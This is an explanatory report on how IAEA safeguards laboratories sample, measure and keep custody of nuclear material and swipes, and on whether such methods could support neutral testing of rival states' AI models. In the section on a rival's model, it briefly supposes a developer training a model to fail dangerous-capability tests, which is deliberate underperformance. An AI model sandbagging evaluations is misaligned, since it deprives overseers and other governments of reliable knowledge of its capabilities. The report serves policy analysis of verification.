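# IAEA safeguards laboratories as a precedent for neutral testing of AI models

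## The IAEA laboratories and why they are cited for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors visit nuclear sites, put seals on containers, install cameras and review each state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium. They also take small samples, and laboratories measure what the samples contain. The agency owns two of these laboratories, at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Most of the others belong to member states, including China, Russia and the United States.

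People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in the agency because states may one day want one country's AI models tested in the same way, by someone the other countries trust. They have mostly focused on the agency as a whole, and much less on the laboratories where the testing happens.

### Correct and complete

By the end of June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most of these agreements require the state to declare its nuclear material and the agency to verify the declaration's "correctness and completeness", as the IAEA puts it in its account of a laboratory opening in 2013. A declaration is correct if the material is present in the declared amount and of the declared kind, and complete if the state has no other nuclear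 material.

To check correctness, inspectors take nuclear material samples, which are small amounts of declared uranium or plutonium ranging from a speck the size of an eyelash to several grams. A laboratory measures how much uranium or plutonium a sample contains and in which isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in mass. The share of uranium-235 largely determines whether uranium suits a reactor or a bomb. The agency uses the laboratory's result and the container's weight to calculate what the whole container holds, then compares the answer with the state's records.

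The IAEA's *Revealing Facts Through Science for Nuclear Verification* sorts discrepancies between accounting records and measurements by size. In a gross defect, whole items are missing. In a partial defect, someone has removed a large part of an item. Inspectors can often detect both on site. A bias defect, in which someone repeatedly removes small amounts over a long time, requires a laboratory. Taking half a per cent from each of two hundred drums, for example, removes a whole drum's worth of uranium, though no single drum looks light.

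Some discrepancy is normal. Steven Balsley, who headed the Nuclear Material Laboratory at the time of that article, pointed out that banks and grocery stores have discrepancies too. The agency wants to know whether the discrepancy is small compared with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one nuclear explosive. In its annual report for 2024, the IAEA counted 240,530 significant quantities under safeguards, so even a very small fractional error in the total would amount to enough material for many nuclear explosives.

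These measurements cover only what the state has chosen to show, so a government with a secret enrichment plant could pass all of them. Checking that a state's declaration is complete requires a different kind of evidence, much of which comes from dust. Inspectors wipe a cotton cloth over walls, benches and equipment and send the cloth to a laboratory. The agency calls this a swipe sample or an environmental sample. Work with uranium or plutonium leaves particles behind, and if those particles do not fit a building's declared history, inspectors have reason to ask what else happened there.

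The agency's yearly conclusions show how much harder completeness is to establish. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 92 others it concluded this only about declared material, which addresses correctness but not yet completeness. The figures barely changed for 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the agency's board in June 2026, again lists 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 whose evaluation is still under way. The same statement notes that in 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities. It attributes the failure to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium to Iran's lack of cooperation, a problem laboratories cannot solve because they depend on inspectors having access.

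States that have renounced nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept them voluntarily and only at selected facilities. The two countries whose AI models other governments would most want to see tested, the United States and China, are both among these five. The nuclear precedent is therefore a good deal weaker for testing the leading AI countries than for testing states that gave something up.

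### Seibersdorf and the network

The agency's site at Seibersdorf opened in 1962, according to *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories* (World Nuclear News). Most of the laboratories there work on food, health and the environment, not safeguards. The safeguards work began after the non-proliferation treaty came into force in 1970 and the agency had more declarations to check. Within a few years it had set up a first Safeguards Analytical Laboratory in a leased building, and the IAEA (2012) dates the laboratory's continuous operation from 1976.

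Swipe sampling arrived only in the mid-1990s, so for roughly its first twenty years the laboratory could do a lot for correctness but very little for completeness. Analysts measure the traces on swipes in masses from nanograms down to femtograms (a femtogram is a millionth of a nanogram), and a little stray dust from another sample could ruin the result. The agency therefore does this work in a clean-room laboratory, which it extended in 2011. In September 2013 it inaugurated a new building for nuclear material, with financial help from at least sixteen states and the European Union. It finished the whole rebuilding by the end of 2015, at a cost of more than 80 million euros.

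There are now two laboratories, which together are still called the Safeguards Analytical Laboratory. The Nuclear Material Laboratory receives uranium, plutonium, diluted solutions of spent fuel and highly radioactive liquid waste. Each sample arrives in a container with an anonymous barcode and a list of the analyses wanted, and the scientists do not know which country it came from. The Environmental Sample Laboratory prepares inspectors' swipe kits, receives and screens every returned swipe, analyses some of them and passes the rest on. At a smaller third laboratory, at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, staff from both the agency and Japan measure nuclear material from the plant.

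The Seibersdorf laboratories pass most of the swipes on to the other members of the Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL), which are outside laboratories that the agency has qualified to work for it. There were 18 of these in nine states in 2012. In mid-2025 the IAEA counted 26, run by the European Commission and thirteen states: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three candidates were going through qualification at the end of 2024. Member states run and pay for their laboratories and charge the agency only a nominal amount, according to *Accomplishing the Mission*, a paper on the modernisation of Seibersdorf.

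According to UKNNL (2026), the British members are its own laboratory at Preston and AWE Aldermaston. UKNNL is the United Kingdom's national nuclear laboratory, and AWE makes the country's nuclear warheads. A state under inspection may well question whether another country's weapons establishment should analyse dust from its buildings.

The laboratories handle a modest number of samples. In 2024 the agency collected 681 nuclear material samples, 582 to check accounts and 99 to characterise material. It also collected 633 environmental samples, which the laboratories analysed as 1,240 subsamples. Sampling is one part of a much larger system, in which the agency also carried out 3,155 verification activities and checked about 25,800 seals that year. Interpreting a measurement depends heavily on the rest of that system. For example, a seal shows that nobody opened the drum, and an inventory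 provides the figure to compare with the measurement.

*The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples but has room for no more than a fifth of the environmental ones, leaving the rest to outside laboratories. All three authors work for the agency and are asking for more capacity, which they say is already short. They report that environmental samples grew from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade. The agency reported more than 400 swipes a year in 2012, so the two counts may not cover quite the same thing. A new laboratory takes two to five years to qualify.

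The agency can check a state's accounts almost entirely in its own building, with its own staff. But when it looks for signs of undeclared activity, a more politically charged accusation, it depends on laboratories that belong to governments or to the European Commission for at least four in five samples. Some of those governments are adversaries of the state under inspection or of one another, so coded labels, duplicate measurements and hidden controls matter most for these samples.

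### A rival's model

The AI models at issue are essentially very long lists of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does what its developers want. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Making one takes enormous computing power and a great deal of money, but copying one only requires copying the file that contains its weights.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model tasks and scores its attempts. The tasks might be exam questions, software with a planted flaw to find, or simulated situations in which the model could break a rule. The evaluator runs the model through a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions around the weights. One harness may let the model answer only once, from memory, while another may let it work for hours, searching files, writing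 and running programs, and correcting its mistakes. The same weights can get very different scores in different harnesses, so a score always describes a model together with its harness.

Suppose a government fears that a rival's newest model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The rival denies it and publishes test results, but these are hard to trust because the rival could have tested a weaker version of the model, used a poor harness, or trained the model to fail those tasks. The worried government offers to run the tests itself, which would require the weights, or at least long and close access to the model. The rival will not hand a strategic asset to the country it least trusts. It also would not accept the verdict, since the other side has its own reasons to find something alarming. The worried government may not even want to show its questions, because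 a good test of whether a model can help with a weapon contains a fair amount of information about the weapon.

Testing AI models resembles nuclear safeguards in several ways. One side makes a claim about something it controls, and the other has reason to doubt the claim but cannot check it directly. The test also has to satisfy people who would each prefer a different result. A third party that both sides trust would resolve this problem, and the IAEA, through its safeguards, is the standing example of such a party working between rival states.

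The analogy with AI fails because a tester cannot learn about a model from a small sample. A gram of uranium oxide from a well-mixed drum has the same composition as the rest of the drum, so the agency can learn about tonnes of material without moving them, and nobody can build a bomb from the gram. A thousandth of a model's weights, however, will not run and reveals almost nothing about what the whole model can do, and the whole model is what the owner wants to protect. Any use of the laboratories' methods for AI has to get around this problem, presumably by bringing the test to the model.

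The two questions about a declaration, whether it is correct and whether it is complete, also apply differently to AI. Checking that a declared model performs as its developer claims looks like a question of correctness. Looking for a secret model in an undeclared data centre is a question of completeness, and no evaluation can answer it, because an evaluation needs a model to work on. But an evaluator who finds that a declared model can do something dangerous that its developer never mentioned has done something closer to what a swipe does inside a declared plant, where it can reveal undeclared activity. Evaluators would use the same method for both jobs, whereas the agency has separate samples and largely separate laboratories for each.

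### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

People have used the phrase "IAEA for AI" for some years to mean different things. The AI policy writer Miles Brundage gives one of the clearer versions in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, based on access and credibility. Access means that inspectors would know where the largest data centres are, check that chips do not go missing and that nobody carries model weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the AI systems trained or run there against safety and security standards. Credibility means that all or nearly all parties would have to regard the body as expert and interested only in the facts. Brundage expects this to come from rigorous processes, professional norms and a highly international staff.

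He favours the idea but acknowledges its limits. He notes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet the country was bombed anyway. He also expects what he calls a last-mile problem. Inspectors can follow large-scale enrichment fairly well, but a decision to build a weapon is much harder to verify. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models yet miss when a company switches off an important safety feature. The dangerous change might take months or only minutes. This is a problem for a testing laboratory because a model's owner can alter the model the day after the test, whereas archived uranium keeps practically the composition it had on the day of the inspection.

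Brundage does not mention the agency's laboratories, but his "rigorous processes" operate there in practice. Outsiders who rely on an international staff must trust its members' character and training. Coded sample labels reduce the need for that trust, because an analyst who does not know which country a sample came from has a hard time favouring or harming that country, whatever his sympathies.

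The most detailed comparison is Christina Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), which takes no side on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed the idea, and that they tend to compare whole organisations, citing differences in the technology, in enforcement or in the role of states. She instead compares individual verification tools. She lists 24 that the agency uses to evaluate a state, grouped by whether the information comes from the state itself, the agency's own field activities, or other sources such as the press and satellite images. For each tool, she looks for a counterpart in AI model development and another in computing hardware. She then assesses how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it needs cooperation between states, who would want it, and how soon it could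 exist.

The full mapping is in an appendix, and the article discusses three of the tools. She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The agency has one that collects news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to sort, and researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States can tell the agency more than their agreements require. AI companies already publish "system cards" on the abilities and risks of their models, and they could add incident reports and detailed results of adversarial testing. The third tool is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemises all its material. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs an international body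 with the power to demand the list.

The ratings are Krawec's own judgements, for which she gives reasons. They measure how easily somebody could set a tool up, not how much the tool would catch. A database of public sources scores well because it needs nothing from the party under scrutiny, but for the same reason it will miss whatever that party does not disclose. Krawec grants that its coverage would be incomplete.

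None of Krawec's three examples is sample analysis, and her article does not discuss the laboratories. This is understandable, since she was looking for changes that people could make soon and singles out tools that do not depend on measuring radioactivity or nuclear material. But the gap is important, because all three examples concern what somebody has declared or published. In safeguards, inspectors have to check the inventory listing, and analysing a sample from the drum is one way to do so. Krawec suggests an AI counterpart to the declaration but not to the measurement. On her scale, an AI counterpart to the laboratories would presumably rate no higher than the hardware list, since it too would need an international body, and that body would need access to the models as well as to an inventory.

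Her general recommendations are compatible with it. She wants any future system to use independent measurements and inspections alongside public sources and voluntary disclosures, so that each can corroborate the others, and she names the auditing of model behaviour as a subject for research. But neither she nor Brundage compares handling a nuclear sample with evaluating a model. Whether the laboratory's methods would work for AI models therefore has to be judged separately for each step.

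### The path of a sample

Between a nuclear site and the agency's conclusion, a sample goes through these steps:

1. Inspectors collect it, as a small amount of declared material or as dust on a cotton cloth.
2. It travels to a laboratory under a chain of custody, the unbroken record showing that the item tested is the item collected and that nobody altered it.
3. A code takes the place of its origin, so that the analysts do not know which country or site it came from.
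4. Where one laboratory's word is not enough, the agency has two or more analyse the same sample, or matching samples, independently.
5. Blind control samples go in among the real ones. The agency knows their correct results and the laboratory does not.
6. The laboratories measure the samples and report to the agency.
7. Evaluators in Vienna compare the results with the state's declaration and with everything else they know about the state.
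8. If the results and the declaration disagree, the agency asks the state for an explanation, which it may or may not get.

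## How nuclear material and swipe samples are measured

Seals, coded labels and hidden controls protect the measurements. Inspectors first work out how many containers of declared material to check, because a plant may have hundreds and no laboratory could analyse them all.

### How many items to check

Inspectors group similar items, such as drums of the same powder, into what the agency calls a stratum, and choose items from it at random. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) gives the basic formula for the number to choose:

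n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the stratum and n is the number to check, rounded up. The agency sets β, the chance it is willing to take of missing a theft. The last symbol, d, is the smallest number of items someone would have to falsify to obtain the amount of material the agency is worried about. It equals that amount divided by the average content of an item, rounded up.

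Suppose a store has 200 cans (N = 200), each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so a thief would have to empty ten cans to get it (d = 10). Suppose also that the agency accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing the theft (β = 0.05). The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, and 200 × (1 − 0.741) is just under 52, so inspectors check 52 cans.

The formula comes from the thief's chance of escaping detection. When inspectors check a fraction n/N of the cans, each emptied can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping selection. All ten escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^10, and setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. It is approximate because it ignores the fact that each can inspectors pick leaves fewer to choose from. The exact calculation accounts for this with the hypergeometric distribution and gives 51 cans. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison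 of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in every case relevant to safeguards the agency's formula requires the same number of samples as the exact method or up to three more, so the approximation errs on the side of caution.

The answer depends on d. If one can held enough plutonium for a bomb, the thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 190 of the 200 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the thief instead took a tenth of the contents of 100 cans, checking six would be enough for the same chance of picking at least one of them. But inspectors would then have to notice that a tenth of a can was missing, which is harder than noticing an empty can.

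This is why the agency divides the sample among several methods. Inspectors can check many items quickly for gross defects. They measure fewer with radiation instruments, which are accurate to within a few per cent, and send material from fewer still to the laboratory. The agency collected 582 accounting samples worldwide in 2024, which would be too few if every item chosen by the formula needed laboratory analysis.

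The formula also requires every item in the stratum to hold the same amount, which real items often do not. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when a thief exploits this by emptying as few items as possible. If some cans held 1 kg, for example, he could empty eight of those instead of ten average ones, and inspectors would need to check 63 cans to keep the same chance of catching him. The calculation also fails if the operator can predict which cans the inspectors will choose.

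### Isotope dilution and mass spectrometry

Sampling can be the largest source of error in a measurement, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). If the powder at the top of a drum differs from the powder at the bottom, a spoonful from the top gives the wrong result for the drum, however carefully the laboratory analyses it. The agency's procedures therefore aim for at least two results per item, so it can estimate how much error comes from taking and preparing the sample.

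In the laboratory, chemists dissolve a weighed amount of the material. They measure its uranium by isotope dilution, because if they tried to extract all the uranium and weigh it, some would stick to the glass or stay behind in the chemicals. They add a known amount of a spike, an isotope that the sample contains practically none of. For uranium, the spike is often uranium-233. They mix it in thoroughly and measure the ratio of the sample's uranium to the spike.

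If the chemists add 1.00 micromole of uranium-233 (a micromole is about 6 × 10^17 atoms) to the solution and then find 2.50 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-233, the solution contains 2.50 micromoles of uranium-238, or about 0.6 milligrams. Losing half of the solution after mixing would not change the result, because it would remove half of each isotope and leave the ratio the same. Biologists count the fish in a lake similarly, by releasing a known number of marked fish and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

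Measuring a second portion, without a spike, gives the proportions of the sample's own isotopes. If it contains 0.050 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238, the first portion held 0.125 micromoles of uranium-235. Together, the two isotopes in the first portion weigh about 0.62 milligrams, and 4.8 per cent of their atoms are uranium-235. If that portion contained 0.71 milligrams of dissolved powder, the powder is 88 per cent uranium by weight, and a drum with 100 kg of it holds 88 kg of uranium.

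The ratios come from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. In the type the Nuclear Material Laboratory uses for these samples, an analyst puts a drop of purified uranium on a thin metal filament and heats it in a vacuum. Atoms evaporate from the filament as ions, which carry an electric charge. An electric field accelerates them into a magnetic field, which bends the paths of light ions more sharply than those of heavy ones, so each isotope lands in a different collector. Light isotopes also evaporate slightly sooner, which would distort the ratio, so the instrument keeps measuring until the whole sample has evaporated. The IAEA manual gives an accuracy of 0.05 per cent for ratios between 0.05 and 20.

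Spent reactor fuel is too radioactive to handle this way. *The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory* (IAEA Bulletin, 1977) describes how staff at a reprocessing plant dissolved the fuel and diluted it 200 to 500 times while inspectors watched. They then sent Seibersdorf a few millilitres containing about a milligram of uranium and 10 to 20 micrograms of plutonium. These amounts were too small for ordinary chemical analysis, but isotope dilution worked well on them.

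The weak point of isotope dilution is the spike. If a bottle contains 1 per cent less uranium-233 than its label states, every result from that bottle will be 1 per cent too high, and repeating the measurement will give the same error. Plutonium adds another risk because it can take several chemical forms, and a spike in one form may separate from a sample in another. Chemists therefore convert both to the same form before purifying them.

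The laboratory also has methods that need no spike. For uranium samples of a gram or so, the standard method is titration, in which an automatic instrument adds a reagent of known strength until it has reacted with all the uranium. Chemists can also heat uranium oxide to about 900°C until its mass stops changing. The oxide then has a known chemical formula, so they can calculate the amount of uranium from its weight. Both methods are somewhat more accurate than isotope dilution but require larger and purer samples.

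### Comparing the result with the declaration

A laboratory result almost never matches the operator's figure exactly, even if everyone is honest. To decide how large a difference to tolerate, the agency separates two kinds of error. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging reduces it. Systematic error, such as that from a mislabelled spike, is the same each time, so averaging does not reduce it.

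*The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes how the agency compares an operator's measurements with an inspector's. For each item, the agency subtracts the inspector's value from the operator's and divides by the operator's value. It then combines the known errors of both sides into one standard deviation, a measure of how far the two values typically differ when the declaration is correct. A shortfall of more than about three standard deviations raises an alarm. If errors are normally distributed, a correctly declared item would raise a false alarm only about once in 700 comparisons.

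The chance of catching a thief who takes 0.5 per cent from each of 200 drums depends heavily on the laboratory's measurement error. The IAEA manual puts the random error of titration at 0.10 per cent and its systematic error at 0.05 per cent. If the operator's measurements are equally good, the alarm threshold for one drum is 0.47 per cent, so a drum short by 0.5 per cent would set off the alarm slightly more than half the time. For isotope dilution, with random and systematic errors of 0.20 per cent each, the threshold is 1.2 per cent, and nearly all drums short by 0.5 per cent would pass.

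The agency therefore also looks for a pattern across drums. It averages the differences between the operator's and inspector's measurements, then multiplies the average by the number of items in the stratum to estimate the total amount missing. The agency calls this estimate the D statistic. Suppose each of the 200 drums should hold 20 kg of uranium, so that the thief has taken 20 kg in all, and the laboratory analyses ten drums. With titration, the alarm threshold for the total is about 10 kg, and the agency would almost certainly notice the theft. With isotope dilution, the threshold is about 36 kg. Analysing all 200 drums would lower it only to 34 kg, because nearly all the remaining error is systematic. In practice, errors in weighing and sampling would raise all these thresholds.

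The thresholds depend on the size of the measurement errors, which the agency estimates from earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues tested these estimates by simulating inspections of a stratum of 200 items. They calculated how many items the agency would think it had to check to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. With only four earlier pairs of measurements, that number was typically wrong by about 13 items. With more data, the error fell to between six and eight items. A new facility, or one with a new measuring method, is therefore harder to verify than one with a long record, even when its operators behave in the same way.

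Comparing individual drums with their records reveals a removal only if the records still list the missing material. An operator could lower the recorded contents to match what is left, and every drum would agree with its label. The loss would then show up in the plant's overall balance, which is the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out and what remains. The result, called material unaccounted for, should be close to zero. But the IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that in a very large plant, ordinary measurement errors can add up to enough to hide a theft.

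### Screening and bulk analysis of swipes

Because facilities don't declare how much uranium dust lies on their workbenches, the agency compares swipes with earlier samples from the same facility. The first samples show what the dust normally contains, and the agency later looks for anything that does not fit. According to Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, the method assumes that even a tightly sealed process lets some material escape, though far too little to affect anyone's health.

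Each cloth is 10 cm square and may pick up millions of dust particles. Staff at the Environmental Sample Laboratory first screen it to decide what to do next. They measure its gamma rays for an hour, which reveals caesium-137, cobalt-60 and other radioactive products of nuclear reactors. Then a robot arm holds the cloth in front of an X-ray tube for four or five hours. This makes each element on the cloth give off X-rays at characteristic energies, and the instrument can detect uranium down to about 35 billionths of a gram per square centimetre. Neither test damages the sample, and the X-ray test works through the plastic bag.

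For bulk analysis, the laboratory burns the whole cloth at 600°C for four hours and dissolves the ash in very pure acid. Analysts archive part of the solution and divide the rest into spiked and unspiked portions, as they do for nuclear material. They extract the uranium and plutonium and measure them with a mass spectrometer. According to Wagman, in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (2022), this takes three to four weeks per sample on average.

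The IAEA manual gives the limit of this method as around a femtogram, which for uranium is about two and a half million atoms. A single grain of uranium oxide one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across contains far more, about 10 billion uranium atoms. Cotton and ordinary dust also contain some natural uranium, so detecting uranium means little unless its amount or isotopes are unusual. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so even a femtogram may be significant. A grain of natural uranium that has spent time in a reactor contains about two femtograms of plutonium.

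These results are much less accurate than those for nuclear material, with amounts measured to within 5 to 10 per cent and isotope ratios to within 1 to 5 per cent. The lower accuracy matters less than it would for a drum of nuclear material, because an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium in a building that should have none does not need to know the precise amount.

### Particle analysis

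Bulk analysis gives only the average enrichment of a sample, which can hide the highly enriched particles inspectors are looking for. A swipe might hold 1,000 particles of natural uranium, which is 0.72 per cent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size that is 60 per cent uranium-235. The average would be (1,000 × 0.72 + 60) ÷ 1,001, or 0.78 per cent. A good bulk measurement might just show that this was above the natural level, but it could not distinguish one highly enriched particle from a thousand very slightly enriched ones, and these would mean quite different things about the building. With 10,000 natural particles, the average would be 0.73 per cent, too close to the natural level for bulk analysis to detect the difference.

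Particle analysis measures the grains separately. One common method is secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS). An analyst vacuums particles off the cloth onto a small disc, and the instrument fires a beam of oxygen ions at them, which knocks uranium ions loose. It makes one image from the uranium-235 ions and another from the uranium-238 ions, and comparing the two gives the enrichment of each particle. The instrument can survey several thousand particles in a session, and the 60 per cent particle stands out from its neighbours. The analyst can then aim the beam at that particle and measure its rarer isotopes, such as uranium-236, which is practically absent from natural uranium but forms in a reactor.

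The number of atoms in a particle limits how accurate the measurement can be. SIMS detects only about one in a thousand of them. A micrometre-sized grain of natural uranium has about 10 billion uranium atoms, so the instrument collects roughly 10 million ions of uranium-238 and 100,000 of uranium-235, and in practice it may collect only a tenth as many. Because ions arrive at random, a count of 10,000 uranium-235 ions has an error of about 1 per cent. The IAEA manual gives an error of 1 to 5 per cent for the enrichment of a single particle of this size, and the error is larger for small or impure particles. Larger SIMS instruments, such as the one the agency has at Seibersdorf, collect more of the ions and are better at separating uranium from molecules of nearly the same mass.

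An older method uses a nuclear reactor to find the particles worth measuring. Analysts spread the dust on plastic film and expose it to neutrons, which split atoms of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The fragments leave tracks in the plastic that can be seen under an ordinary microscope after etching. A particle of 60 per cent uranium-235 would leave about 80 times as many tracks as a particle of natural uranium of the same size. The analyst moves the chosen particle to a filament and measures it in a mass spectrometer like those used for nuclear material. For particles between 1 and 5 micrometres across, the result is accurate to better than 1 per cent for the main isotopes. The method also works on particles as small as a tenth of a micrometre, but less accurately. It requires access to a reactor and someone experienced enough to choose the right particles by eye.

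Particle analysis is faster than bulk analysis as well as more specific. It usually takes a few days, according to Wagman, and newer instruments may speed it up further. For *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*, Chasse (2025) interviewed scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States about a method that quickly distinguishes natural, depleted and low-enriched particles.

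Particle analysis does not replace bulk analysis, however, because analysts can only measure particles that come off the cloth and that they then find. Plutonium from a dried splash of solution may be spread too thinly over the cotton to form a recognisable particle, but dissolving the whole cloth would still collect it. The IAEA describes bulk analysis as the more sensitive of the two methods. Laboratories therefore typically receive samples for both at the same time, according to *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016). Dixit traces swipe sampling to the 1990s, when inspectors in Iraq could not inspect a bombed nuclear plant in the usual way and wiped items from it instead. They found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which a single average would have concealed.

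### Dating a particle

If inspectors find a particle of highly enriched uranium, a government might say that it dates from a programme that it ended and declared decades ago. Laboratories can check this claim using radioactive decay. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, and purifying the uranium removes the thorium. The ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 therefore shows how long ago the uranium was last purified.

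For ages that are short compared with uranium-234's half-life of 245,500 years, the age is approximately the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 atoms multiplied by 354,000 years (the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2). According to a calculation in the IAEA manual, a micrometre-sized particle of 93 per cent enriched uranium contains about 100 million atoms of uranium-234 and 2,820 of thorium-230 after ten years. The ratio is 0.0000282, which gives the correct age.

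For a particle one micrometre across, an instrument that detects one atom in a thousand would record about three thorium ions, far too few to distinguish an age of ten years from five or twenty. A particle ten micrometres across has a thousand times as many atoms, so dating it is much more feasible. A little thorium left in the uranium during purification would also make it look older than it is.

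The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which describes techniques the agency wanted help developing, listed a procedure for dating particles by SIMS as something still to be put into use. So at least in those years, dating was harder to rely on than measuring enrichment, although the agency's popular accounts list age among the things particle analysis can reveal.

### How an evaluation score compares

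These measurements can persuade a suspicious government partly because of who performs them and how. They also describe a physical quantity in a unit that everyone accepts, come with a stated uncertainty, and can be repeated by any qualified laboratory. How far an AI evaluation shares these three advantages must be inferred from what each number means.

A drum of uranium enriched to 4.8 per cent uranium-235 has that enrichment whether or not anyone measures it. An AI model's evaluation score, by contrast, depends on the test harness and the choice of tasks as well as on the model. An evaluator with access to the model's weights could establish their exact values, but nobody can yet tell from those values whether the model could help someone design a pathogen, which is what a worried government wants to know.

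Evaluations also lack an agreed unit. A kilogram of uranium is the same amount in Seibersdorf and Beijing, so an inspector can subtract one measurement from another and ask whether the difference is too large. If a developer reports 60 per cent on its own test and an outside evaluator finds 45 per cent on a different one, the 15-point difference has no clear meaning. Evaluators can grade tasks by how long a skilled person takes to do them, which gives the results a unit of time, but the results still depend on which tasks they choose and which people they ask.

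Evaluators can calculate the random part of a score's uncertainty just as chemists do for a measurement. If a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of a larger pool, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and adding tasks reduces it. Systematic error is a much bigger problem. A poor harness lowers the score every time, and having seen the questions during training raises it every time, so repeating the test reveals neither error. Chemists estimate their systematic errors by measuring reference materials of known composition. Evaluators have no generally accepted reference model with known abilities, so the margin of error on a score usually leaves out what may be the largest error.

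Testing AI models involves almost the same problem with averages. An overall score resembles a bulk analysis, and one dangerous response among thousands of harmless ones barely affects it. Evaluators can examine responses individually, but they need enough of them. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. This calculation is close to the one for plutonium cans, and it fails for a similar reason if the test attempts do not represent what the model does elsewhere.

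An evaluation of an AI model is, in a narrow sense, easier to repeat than a chemical analysis. Analysts have to burn a swipe to measure its total contents, but an evaluator can run the same weights, harness and tasks as often as the owner permits without using them up. Another evaluator with the same files should get nearly the same score, apart from the randomness in the model's answers.

Laboratories can also refine each other's procedures and check results with a different method. The standard titration for uranium came from the British laboratory at Winfrith in 1964. The New Brunswick Laboratory in the United States refined it, and Seibersdorf has used it since 1974. Particle analysis has spread in a similar way. JRC's *Environmental sample analysis* describes how the European Commission's laboratory at Karlsruhe began analysing swipes in the 1990s and became one of the agency's first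 network laboratories for particles. Chemists can check a titration by weighing the oxide or by isotope dilution, which work on different principles, and if the results disagree, they know that at least one is wrong. But two AI evaluators who each build their own test of the same ability may get different scores even if neither has made a mistake.

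## Chain of custody from collection to test

Even an accurate mass spectrometer measurement will lead to the wrong conclusion if an operator has switched the vial or an inspector has brought in dust on his sleeve from another country's enrichment plant. Inspectors keep a chain of custody to guard against both.

Stray dust can ruin a swipe sample but makes no difference to a gram of uranium oxide, so the main danger to a nuclear material sample is that someone replaces it.

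### Collecting and sending a sample

For swipes, the chain of custody begins in the clean room at Seibersdorf, where staff pack and certify the sampling kits. They prepared about 1,000 a year when the IAEA published its 2011 manual. A kit holds six to ten cotton cloths, two pairs of gloves, plastic bags, labels, a pen, a form for the sample's details and a roll of aluminium foil, which gives the inspector a clean surface to work on. According to the IAEA, inspectors open the sealed packages only in the area they will sample. These steps protect against cloths that already have uranium on them. Because the IAEA supplies the cloths, the state under inspection cannot doctor them.

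Before taking samples, inspectors swipe their own clothing. An inspector may have spent the previous week in a plant that handles enriched uranium, and Wagman explains that the extra swipe accounts for any particles he brought with him. If the same unusual particles turn up on his jacket and on a facility wall, the agency has no case against the facility. A swipe of his jacket can still miss a particle on his shoe. Rauf (2016), who used to coordinate verification policy at the agency, writes in *Environmental Sampling in Iran* that inspectors have carried contamination from one country to another in a few cases.

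Inspectors then work in pairs. One handles the used swipes and the other handles the clean equipment, which Wagman says is to avoid contamination. Working in pairs presumably also makes it harder for a bribed or hostile inspector to replace a swipe.

Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes each cloth going into its own plastic bag, and all the bags going into a larger one with the paperwork. Without separate bags, dust could move from one cloth to another, and the agency might detect uranium in the building but look for its source in the wrong room. In Rauf's slightly different account, all six cloths from a kit go back into one bag, and inspectors fill three or four such bags at each location and seal them on the spot.

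A seal on a bag or container shows the laboratory whether anyone has opened it, though it does not stop them from doing so. It works only if a forger cannot replace it with a convincing copy and if someone examines it on arrival. According to the IAEA, any interruption in the chain of custody stops the process, which then has to start again. If a seal is damaged, the agency therefore loses a sample and may have to make a second trip, which is much better than making a false accusation. But the delay could benefit a state with something to hide if it can clean the site before the inspectors return.

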